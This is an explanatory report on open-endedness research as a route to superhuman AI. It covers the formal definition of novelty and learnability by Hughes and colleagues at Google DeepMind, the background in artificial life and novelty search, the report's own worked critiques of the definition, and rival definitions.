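# Open-endedness research at Google DeepMind as a route to artificial superintelligence

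## What is open-ended AI, and where did the idea come from?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing artifacts that are both novel and learnable to a given observer. An artifact is anything the system produces in sequence, such as a game level, a proof, a program or a strategy for Go. The observer is the person or model that tries to predict future artifacts. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) defined open-endedness mathematically and argued that any AI able to outdo all humans across a wide range of tasks must have it. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

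In most machine learning, engineers choose a fixed task and a way to score it, and an algorithm tries to raise the score. The run ends when the algorithm solves the problem or gets stuck. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) contrast this with biological evolution, which they liken to a single run of a single algorithm that still hasn't finished after several billion years. Evolution keeps going partly because its solutions create new problems. Trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and they made the giraffe's way of life possible. Human technology grows in a similar way, as inventions spread from person to person and become material for later ones, with no overall goal directing the sequence.

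### Basic terms

An agent is a system that observes an environment, such as a game, a simulation or a real setting, and chooses actions in it. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

An agent that practises on one obstacle course mostly learns that course. Researchers who want broader skill vary the tasks, and the order matters because an agent learns little from tasks it has already mastered or cannot begin to solve. A self-generated curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that the learning system itself chooses or invents, without a human writing each one. DeepMind's agent AdA trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, and the training procedure prioritised those with the most learning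 potential. Hughes and colleagues say AdA kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. They attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

More, and more varied, environments would ease the first of those limits. One possible source is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens next from past events and the action taken. If it can simulate many different places, an agent can practise in all of them without programmers building each by hand. The other ingredient is a foundation model, such as Google's Gemini, which is a large model trained on broad data that engineers can adapt to many uses. Hughes and colleagues value foundation models because training on human writing captures some of what people find interesting, which helps to guide a search that could otherwise go in any direction.

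### What "superintelligence" means here

Hughes and colleagues took the definition of their target, artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), from other DeepMind researchers. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

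| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | None |
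| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; a system here would be ASI |

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, beats the world's top scientists at that one task, so it is superhuman but narrow. ASI is a general system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. It might also have skills that people lack altogether. Morris and colleagues suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals as a possible example.

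Their scheme grades systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. A machine could in principle qualify without being conscious or deployed. The scheme does not require open-endedness, so Hughes and colleagues have to argue for that connection. Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks make up "a wide range" or what share of them a system must pass, and they proposed no benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, still names a lack of empirical grounding as the obstacle and offers a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a first step towards measurement.

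### Artificial life

The study of open-endedness began in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software and other artificial media. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to work by Lindgren in 1991 and Ray in 1996. Thomas Ray had built Tierra, in which small self-copying programs compete for the resources of a virtual computer, with no goal beyond surviving and reproducing. In several runs, parasitic programs appeared, followed by programs immune to them, though nobody had scripted either development.

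Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, observed that Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produced a rich variety of organisms at first but later petered out, whereas life on Earth has kept generating new forms for some four billion years. Open-endedness was also hard to measure. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced a set of "activity statistics" meant to gauge how open-ended such a system was, and one artificial world, Geb, met the test's highest standard. Yet Stanley and colleagues thought anyone watching could see that Geb and similar systems fell far short of nature. Either the test had missed the quality that mattered or researchers did not agree on what that quality was. Stanley and colleagues suspected that judgements of innovation depend partly on the judge's viewpoint, an idea that reappears in the 2024 definition, which includes an observer.

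Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, tried a simpler approach than adding lifelike detail to artificial worlds, which many in the field had concluded was necessary. They reasoned that if open-ended evolution is the continual production of novel forms, a program can reward novelty directly, on any problem, without simulating an ecosystem. Their 2008 paper, *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, first presented the method, and they published a fuller account three years later.

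### Novelty search and stepping stones

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each by how close it is to the goal, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that on hard problems this score is often misleading. Their example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and lets go only after you push them together. If you judged progress by the distance between your fingers, you would reject the one move that works. The intermediate steps towards a distant goal, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, often do not resemble the goal.

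Novelty search drops the goal from the scoring. The researcher first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour, for example by the spot where a robot ends up. The program then scores each candidate by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and a high ρ means the search has found few similar behaviours. Sufficiently novel behaviours enter the archive, so repeating them later gets a lower score. When a two-legged robot is learning to walk, a score for distance covered may favour the robot that falls furthest forward, which doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until few are left, and then the robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

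The main experiment put simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Small neural networks steered the robots, and the same evolutionary algorithm evolved the networks in every condition, with only the score changed. Both methods always solved the easier maze, but novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for the goal-based score. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, the goal-based score in 3, and random selection in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal helped no more than chance. In a separate test, novelty search also produced simulated robots that walked significantly further.

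Two of the follow-up tests show the method's limits. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the hard maze's outer wall, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the goal-based score, because a robot could now score as novel by wandering to new spots in the empty space outside. When they described a robot's behaviour by its distance from the goal instead of its position, success on the enclosed maze dropped to 11 of 40 runs, because that description treats robots in quite different places as alike. Novelty search therefore depends on a person's choice of which differences count, and on a setting that rules out most pointless ones. The result is strong under those conditions, but it does not show that goals are useless in general, and Lehman and Stanley themselves say novelty search is no panacea.

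Later algorithms brought quality back in. Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of good solutions of many different kinds, so that a run on robot bodies might return the fastest tall thin robot, the fastest short heavy one and so on. A design that evolved in one category can take over another if it performs better there. Jeff Clune, who helped to develop these methods, compares this to the microwave oven, which grew out of radar research and not out of efforts to heat food faster. (Examples like this come from looking back at inventions that worked. They illustrate the stepping-stone idea without showing how often a direct search would have failed.)

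All these methods eventually run out of new things to find. A maze, for example, has only so many places to end up in. Stanley and colleagues expected such searches to stop producing anything interesting within days of launch. They thought the methods lacked a way to generate new problems along with new solutions.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune made that missing piece part of a plan for building general AI. In *AI-GAs* (2019), written while he was at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, he described the dominant approach as manual. Researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and somebody must eventually fit dozens or hundreds of them together. His alternative, the AI-generating algorithm, would learn as much of this as possible automatically. It has three parts, which he calls pillars:

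- learning the architecture, meaning the layout of the neural network, where engineers now design it;
- learning the learning algorithm, so that an agent becomes better at picking up new tasks;
- generating the environments and training data from which agents learn.

Clune offered two main reasons to expect this to work. The first is that learned components have tended to replace hand-made ones in machine learning. In computer vision, programmers once wrote rules by hand, then designed visual features and let a program combine them, and from about 2012 let networks learn the whole process. The second is that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, has already produced human minds. This shows only that the route exists given what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he treats finding a version that needs less as the real research question. He thought his approach was more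 likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

He considered environment generation the least understood of the three pillars and probably the hardest. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, supplies ever stronger opponents but only within one game, so an agent that plays only Go will never learn to drive or write poetry. He also thought it unrealistic to optimise environments directly for producing intelligence, because a test of intelligence can't guide learning until the learner is already quite intelligent. He preferred an open-ended process that keeps adding challenges together with agents able to meet them. POET, an algorithm he developed with colleagues, did this on a small scale. It altered obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot, kept the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents,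 and let agents transfer between courses.

POET described each course by a few numbers, such as the width of gaps and the height of tree stumps, so it could never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess, however long it ran. Clune called a way of describing environments "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment, by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can carry out any computation. His candidate was a neural network that generates training data or whole worlds for another network. In an early test, such a generator produced strange, unrecognisable images, and a student network trained on them learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than one trained on real digits. However, that test had a fixed target, so it provides little evidence about open-ended generation. Clune also warned that a space containing every environment may be too large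 to search, and he had not settled what the generator's own reward should be.

### The team at Google DeepMind

Tim Rocktäschel, a computer scientist at University College London, became leader of DeepMind's Open-Endedness team in May 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He had previously led a reinforcement learning team at Facebook AI Research. Stanley had also led a research team on open-endedness at OpenAI, according to SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I*. An undated recruitment notice, DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Open-Endedness*, describes the team's purpose as designing systems "capable of producing unbounded complexity", with the potential to surprise both learning agents and human observers.

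In a 2024 talk in Cambridge, *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, Rocktäschel called for agents that set their own problems and goals, large world models that give those agents endless environments to learn in, and work connecting open-ended methods to large language models so that AI could improve itself. Rocktäschel (2025), in *Open-Endedness and World Models*, credited Stanley, Lehman and Clune with pioneering the approach in AI and said that pursuing superintelligence requires moving away from narrow objectives. He has since left DeepMind and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, as Pratty (2026) reported in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*. Roberta Raileanu now leads DeepMind's open-endedness team, according to a 2026 profile by Air Street Press.

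The 2024 position paper makes the case for this programme, and two other DeepMind projects, Genie and SIMA, supply working parts of it. Genie is a family of world models that generate playable environments, an attempt at Clune's third pillar that falls well short of Darwin-completeness. The bibliography dblp lists 25 authors for the first Genie paper, including Clune and seven of the position paper's eight. Two of the seven, Jack Parker-Holder and Michael Dennis, belonged to the Open-Endedness team, according to TWIML AI's *Jack Parker-Holder* and MATS's *Michael Dennis*. A separate DeepMind group, which publishes as the SIMA Team, built SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) to follow spoken-style instructions in 3D video games. DeepMind has since combined the two projects by having SIMA agents practise in worlds that Genie generated.

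## How did the 2024 paper define open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of an observer's predictions. They wanted to formalize a remark by Lisa Soros, an artificial-life researcher, that an open-ended system surprises its observers "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". A system is surprising if the observer's prediction error rises, and it makes sense in retrospect if that error falls as the observer sees more. Neither condition refers to evolution, goals or intelligence, so both can apply to a research lab or a game-playing program as well as to a simulated ecosystem.

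### The two conditions

A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, and an observer looks at them in order. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later artifact X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures the error in that prediction. For example, if a student reads a lab's first ten papers and tries to predict the contents of the thirtieth, the student's error is ℓ(10, 30). Below, E means an average over any randomness in what the system produces.

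The system shows novelty if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

The condition means that if the observer stops learning at any time t, then for any later artifact T, there is always an artifact after T that the observer would predict less well than T. Artifacts may still get no harder to predict for a while. Hughes and colleagues compare this to "potential surprise", an idea from economics, which is how surprised you would be by an outcome if you still saw the world as you do today when it happened.

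The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This condition requires that the observer predict any given future artifact better after seeing more of the sequence. It is demanding because every additional artifact must improve the observer's prediction of every later one. A system is open-ended for a given observer if and only if it meets both conditions.

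Most informal accounts of open-endedness require the artifacts to be interesting. Hughes and colleagues represent interestingness through the observer's choice of loss, not as a separate term in their formulas. For example, a student who studies a paper's method and ignores its font is using a loss that counts errors about the method but not the font. They require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent others that it found novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended.

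### Different observers, different verdicts

Suppose a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel, but it cannot learn the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace can analyse every design, but none of them surprises it. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both surprising and instructive, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

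Two imaginary televisions show why both novelty and learnability are necessary. The first displays uniform random noise. The observer gradually learns the distribution of the noise, but nothing then gets harder to predict, so the novelty condition isn't met. Under a strict reading of the formula, it is never met, because all frames follow the same distribution and an observer who stops learning at any point has the same expected error on frame 500 as on frame 50. On the second television, someone occasionally changes the channel to an arbitrary new distribution. Each change may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so watching for longer doesn't generally reduce the error and the learnability condition isn't met.

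The 2024 paper's example of an open-ended system is a research lab whose papers a student at another lab reads. The papers are novel because later ones are harder to predict from what the student already knows. If the student knows only Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict, quantum mechanics is harder, and present-day particle physics is harder still. The papers are also learnable because reading the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict, which is one reason papers cite their predecessors.

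### Time horizons

Real observers stop watching at some point. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended, with time horizon τ, if the conditions hold for t and T below τ. They call it infinitely open-ended if the conditions hold however large τ becomes. AdA, whose novelty levelled off, is their example of the finite kind. (The last artifact before the horizon has no successor inside it, so the novelty formula needs a slightly looser reading in the finite case.)

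The horizon depends on the observer's memory as well as on the system. Someone reading Wikipedia from simple articles to complex ones would keep finding surprises, and earlier articles would help with later ones, until the reader began to forget. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, so a longer history no longer helps. In a narrow field such as elliptic-curve cryptography, the reader would instead run out of novel articles. An AI with a larger memory might still judge a system open-ended after people no longer could, so Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers where safety is concerned.

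### Two variants

The learnability condition is so strict that Hughes and colleagues suggest a probabilistic alternative, which they describe as weaker and more practical:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ, for all t < t′ < T

With δ = 0.05, the chance that a longer history fails to reduce the error would be less than one in twenty. The researchers leave open whether δ should be constant or depend on the times involved, and they propose relaxing novelty in a similar way. They expect several versions of the definition to be useful for different purposes, much as mathematicians work with several notions of convergence.

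The paper also restates the definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a binary string, using what it has learned from the artifacts so far. L(t, T) is the length of the string that encodes artifact T after the observer has seen t artifacts. The system is novel if, for any t and T, some later artifact T′ has L(t, T′) > L(t, T), so that later artifacts contain more information for an observer who has stopped learning. It is learnable if L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t′ is later than t, because a longer history reveals patterns that shorten the string.

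The encoding may lose some detail, as long as the reconstruction error stays below a chosen threshold. Plotting the fewest bits needed to encode an artifact against the error allowed gives its rate-distortion curve. A broader version of the definition compares entire curves, so the result does not depend on one threshold. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the compression version is equivalent to the original "under appropriate conditions", which they do not specify.

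### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is the paper's leading example of a system that is open-ended but narrow. Its artifacts are the successive policies it produced during training. They are novel to expert players because they win with moves that professionals would rarely play. They are learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it. Further training still produced policies that could beat a person who had learned from the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues say the same of other programs that learn by self-play, including those for chess, StarCraft II and Diplomacy.

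This is a plausible reading of how experts experienced AlphaGo, but it is inferred from AlphaGo's wins and unusual moves. Hughes and colleagues do not report human prediction errors over a series of AlphaGo policies, which are needed to apply the formulas.

AlphaGo lacks this breadth because it only plays Go, so it cannot combine ideas from distant sciences or act over very different timescales. The rules of Go keep the search manageable, and Hughes and colleagues think people find the results novel and learnable largely because people invented the game. AlphaGo was also its own observer during training, since it played against its own policy and learned from what its search discovered. Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for an observer inside the system whose judgements help to improve it.

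Whether AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows the optimal strategy for Go and predicts how often AlphaZero will beat it. No AlphaZero policy ever surprises this oracle. AlphaZero's play becomes novel to an average player earlier in its training than to an expert, but the average player eventually can no longer work out how to improve by watching such an unusual style. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system stays open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers.

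Hughes and colleagues also admit that an open-ended system need not explore its whole domain, because novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". Other researchers used adversarial search, which looks for an opponent's weaknesses, to find strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero. The strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-play had produced superhuman programs but left them with an elementary weakness. Showing that a system has no such blind spots requires a separate test.

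### A process that discovers nothing

Both conditions can also hold when nothing interesting is happening. The calculations below are original to this report.

Take a random walk. A point starts at zero, and at each step it moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance one. An observer who knows this can do no better than predict that the point will stay where it is. The variances of the steps add up, so under squared error the expected loss is

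E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

After the observer has seen two steps, its expected error is 3 for position 5 and 6 for position 8. The error keeps growing for later positions, so the walk is novel. Once the observer has seen five steps, its expected error for position 8 falls from 6 to 3, so the walk is learnable. The walk meets both conditions forever, although it produces no discoveries and the observer already knows its rule.

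Whether the walk counts as open-ended depends on the loss, and the definition gives little guidance on choosing one. If the loss scores predictions of each step's size instead of the point's position, the expected error is 1 at every moment, and the walk fails both conditions. One could object that squared error on position is an uninteresting loss, but the observer has to fix the loss without knowing the system, and squared error on position is an ordinary choice for tracking a moving object.

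Another reply uses a practical step that Hughes and colleagues mention when they discuss curious agents that get stuck watching sources of noise. An algorithm can estimate the irreducible randomness, the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew exactly how the process worked, and subtract it from the loss. For the random walk, irreducible randomness accounts for the entire loss, T − t, so the remainder is zero everywhere and the novelty disappears.

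The subtraction is not part of the formal definition, and it does not deal with every such case. Suppose the walk has a constant drift of unknown size, which the observer estimates from the average step so far. After the subtraction, the expected remaining error is (T − t)²/t. This grows with T and shrinks as t increases, so the walk passes again, even though the observer has only one number to learn.

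The definition also sets no minimum for how much harder to predict later artifacts must become. Suppose the expected loss is 1 − 2^−(T−t), which is 0.5 for the next artifact, 0.75 for the one after that and 0.875 for the third, and never reaches 1. Learnability holds, and so does novelty, because every artifact is harder to predict than the one before. Yet all the increases after the tenth artifact add up to less than 0.001.

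| Process | Error on artifact 5 after seeing 2 | Error on artifact 8 after seeing 2 | Error on artifact 8 after seeing 5 | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 3 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Random walk, irreducible randomness subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Walk with unknown drift, irreducible randomness subtracted | 4.5 | 18 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Shrinking surprise, 1 − 2^−(T−t) | 0.875 | 0.984 | 0.875 | Yes |

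The probabilistic version, though supposedly weaker than the original condition, is stricter in these cases because it compares individual errors rather than averages. If the walk's steps are normally distributed, a prediction of position 8 made after five steps is no better than one made after two steps in about 35% of cases, so δ = 0.05 rules out the walk. It would probably also rule out many useful systems, since a student who reads one more paper often gets no better at predicting a much later one.

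The compression version of the definition rules out ever-smaller increases in surprise. The length of an encoding is a whole number of bits, so each increase is at least one bit and the encodings must grow without limit. This version also requires each new artifact to shorten the encoding of every later one by at least one bit, which would be true of few real sequences. The definition excludes plain noise and repetition, but a system that meets it may still discover very little.

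### Rival definitions

Hughes and colleagues say their definition overlaps considerably with a recent one by Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. Under that definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, it will produce something after t that is new from that observer's perspective. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things. Sigaud and colleagues do not say what makes something new. The observer may be a person with a private opinion or an algorithm with an explicit measure.

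Sigaud and colleagues point out that trivial processes can qualify as open-ended. An agent might set itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, without end. Another might aim for ever higher speeds that approach but never reach its physical maximum. They suggest that a demanding observer could require the goals to be substantially new, or require the process to generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals of the same kind. The 2024 definition rules out counting more directly, because an observer who has learned the rule predicts every number correctly and finds no novelty. It has more trouble with the approach to a limit, which resembles the shrinking surprises described above.

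Sigaud and colleagues consider the main limitation of their definition to be that it does not require the agent to get better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, criticize novelty and learnability for the same reason, arguing that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance.

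Their alternative measures useful information. They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that depends on some unknown facts about the environment, written θ. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose actions that earn ρ on average:

B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

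Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action reveals about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent over the time so far keeps growing in proportion to time.

Standard bandit problems fail this test. With eight possible actions, three bits are enough to specify any of them, so the measure can never exceed three bits, however much else the agent learns. Problems with infinitely many actions also fail if the actions' average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, because the measure then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

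Zhu and Van Roy therefore construct an environment that passes. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The reward is the total value of the switches that the agent turns on, plus some noise. Most switches lower the reward, so the agent has to find out which ones raise it, and there are always more to find. With Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent guesses the hidden values and acts as if the guess were true. This fails here because the agent tries to turn on infinitely many switches at once, but a modified version achieves open-ended learning.

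The bit-equivalent assigns no value to a random walk, since watching one doesn't help anyone earn a higher reward. But the measure requires a reward, and novelty search was designed to avoid using a fixed score. The theory also covers only bandit problems so far, which are much simpler than games or scientific research.

### Can anyone measure it?

Some artificial-life researchers doubt that an objective measure is possible. In a 2016 workshop talk, Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros argued that what counts as interesting is subjective, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019). The same paper describes a simple model by Hintze that endlessly produces new entities, although they are all statistically similar. Counting new entities would give that model a high score. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues) reports a similar case from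 a 2015 workshop in York, where Alastair Channon observed that digital organisms rewarded for longer bit strings would trivially keep evolving new adaptations.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham raise a different objection. They argue that an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways its current model does not describe, so any measure built on that model will miss what is new. At the York workshop, Hickinbotham had presented a measure that reduces a system's evolutionary activity to a single number. He and Stepney later applied several measures to long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which parasites and their hosts drive each other's evolution. They concluded that researchers should start with general measures and then devise others for the particular system, according to Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on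 Open-Ended Evolution*. In the same issue, Channon offers a more optimistic proposal, which combines five methods of analysis into one procedure that tests for continuing adaptive novelty and growing complexity.

Hughes and colleagues accept that open-endedness depends on the observer, but they argue that it can still be measured. Once you fix the observer and the loss, experiments can check whether a system is open-ended. If the observers are people, for example, you can test how well people predict the system's artifacts. They also raise the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree, if being reasonable means predicting roughly as Solomonoff induction does. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it is only a theoretical standard.

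The reply works better against the charge of subjectivity than against Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection. The observer's model can learn, but the loss has to stay fixed. A loss that compares positions on a Go board would not apply if the system started to invent other games. Somebody would have to choose a new loss, and scores from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.

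Both definitions are also hard to test because they refer to an endless future. Sigaud and colleagues note that you would have to wait forever to see whether an agent succeeds. They suggest counting the new goals that an agent discovers and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps rising, even logarithmically, and not if it levels off. However, a finite record cannot settle the question, because a curve that is still rising may flatten later. The time horizons of Hughes and colleagues permit a more modest claim, that a system was open-ended for a particular observer over a particular period.

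For practical use, Hughes and colleagues propose asking people or language models to rate novelty and learnability, or training a prediction algorithm on the artifacts as they arrive. The prediction algorithm comes closest to the formulas, since it yields an error for each combination of t and T. Ratings are easier to collect, but a judge's opinion that something looks new is different from a measured rise in prediction error.

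Some researchers have since used the definition without turning it into a measurement. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it as a framework for identifying risks, while noting that observers may judge novelty differently. Artificial life researchers still use older measures. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), a study of simulated worlds in which lifelike patterns form and move, lists evolutionary activity statistics, compression-based measures and a set of tools called MODES, which assess diversity, complexity and the capacity to evolve in different ways. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of related simulations, still describes the definition of open-endedness as debated and calls for robust metrics.

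*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines the share of short word sequences that do not occur in a model's training data with a score for quality on the task. In tests on Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, larger models and further training after the initial phase improved the balance between originality and quality. Most attempts to increase a finished model's novelty made its output more original but lowered the quality. This metric compares each output with a fixed body of text, whereas the 2024 definition would require an observer who reads the outputs in order and whose errors in predicting later ones change as they read.

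## Why would a superhuman intelligence have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any ASI will be open-ended, and also that building open-ended systems is the fastest way to get one. They do not set the argument out as a list, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. An ASI, by definition, does a wide range of tasks better than any human can.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
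3. An ASI must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.
4. A model of a fixed dataset cannot stay novel to an observer who has learned that dataset.
5. Open-endedness is "experiential". To keep producing things that are new and instructive to someone, a system has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what that person has come to expect. Nobody could efficiently collect the data for this skill in advance.
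6. Training ever-larger models on existing data will therefore not be enough to reach ASI, and the fastest route combines foundation models with algorithms that gather new data as they go.

They sketch four overlapping paths to such a combination. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions shape the experience it learns from, and the agent may also set its own goals. In self-improvement, a model uses tools such as search engines and code interpreters to test and revise its work, then learns from the result. Task generation keeps supplying problems that are hard for the agent but within its reach, perhaps inside a learned world model. Evolutionary algorithms use a language model to make meaningful changes to text or code and select the most promising variants.

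### Does outperforming people require endless discovery?

Humans invent, but whether an ASI must also invent depends on which tasks it has to do. No human could beat the imaginary oracle that already has the optimal strategy for Go, but it would play the same strategy forever and discover nothing. Similarly, a general system whose skills never changed might translate, diagnose illnesses and write software better than anyone alive. It could then meet Morris and colleagues' definition of ASI without being open-ended.

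The argument is much stronger if scientific research and invention are among the tasks. To outdo the best scientists, a system has to discover things nobody knows, and a fixed stock of skills and facts won't be enough for long. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks unsettled, but it would be odd to call a system superintelligent if people were still better at science.

Even then, it doesn't follow that an ASI must keep making discoveries forever. A scientist makes a limited number of discoveries in a career. Societies keep making them for centuries, but an ASI only has to outdo each human, not all of humanity over its history. The argument supports at most finite open-endedness, with a horizon of perhaps a few decades. This claim is easier to defend than the one the paper's title suggests, but it is less distinctive, because Hughes and colleagues already credit AdA with finite open-endedness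 over about a month.

### The finished system and the process that builds it

AlphaGo's open-endedness came from the series of policies it produced during training. If DeepMind had stopped the training at any point after AlphaGo surpassed the best human players, the program would still have beaten them. An open-ended process can therefore produce a superhuman system that is not itself open-ended.

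Hughes and colleagues also accept that a process can lead to general AI without being endlessly novel. They note that if the goal of one of Clune's AI-generating algorithms were to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human, the algorithm could stop producing anything new once it succeeded.

Even if every ASI will be open-ended, it does not follow that researchers should pursue open-endedness in order to build one. Every Olympic champion attracts reporters, but seeking out reporters is a poor way to train. Lehman and Stanley's work on novelty search makes the case for pursuing open-endedness harder to defend. If the stepping stones to a distant goal seldom resemble it, the systems that lead to ASI may not look open-ended at all, and a laboratory that favoured the most open-ended-looking projects could miss them. The case for pursuing open-endedness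 therefore has to rest on the claims about data and experience.

### What follows from a fixed dataset?

Hughes and colleagues give the fixed-dataset argument in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. Suppose that each output of a model is an independent draw from a fixed distribution p, and that an observer who has seen t outputs predicts the next ones with a distribution q_t. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the actual output. The expected loss on any later output T is then

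E[ℓ(t, T)] = H(p) + D(p ‖ q_t)

H(p), the entropy of p, is the irreducible randomness. D(p ‖ q_t) measures how far the observer's estimate is from p, and it shrinks towards zero as a good learner sees more. T does not appear on the right-hand side, so the novelty condition fails, as it did for the television showing random noise. They therefore conclude that the foundation models of 2024 were not open-ended for any observer able to model the training data.

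No person is such an observer, because nobody can read, let alone remember, all the text that goes into a large language model. The paper concedes that these models may therefore look open-ended to people over a broad range of subjects, but it cites narrower tests, such as planning, that showed their limits. The planning studies it cites date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

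The formula also assumes that outputs are independent. A model that builds on its earlier outputs breaks this assumption, as Hughes and colleagues recognise. They say that a model could in principle keep recombining the ideas in its context (the text it is currently working from) if some external measure could separate valid combinations from invalid ones.

Someone who has read every published mathematical proof still can't predict the proof of an open conjecture, even if the axioms already settle whether it is true. They need more computation, not more data. Go is similar, since its rules fit on a page but people have explored its strategies for centuries. The fixed-dataset argument therefore shows that repeatedly sampling from a learned distribution is not open-ended, but it doesn't show that a model trained on a fixed dataset would stop making discoveries if it had time to search and a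 way to check its work.

Hughes and colleagues also limit their claim about experience. They accept that a sufficient dataset must be possible, since any future ASI will have been trained on some body of data. But they doubt that anyone could assemble it beforehand, because people seldom keep a full and orderly record of how ideas and inventions develop. They would rather copy the scientific method, in which researchers form a hypothesis, test it against evidence and add the result to what they know.

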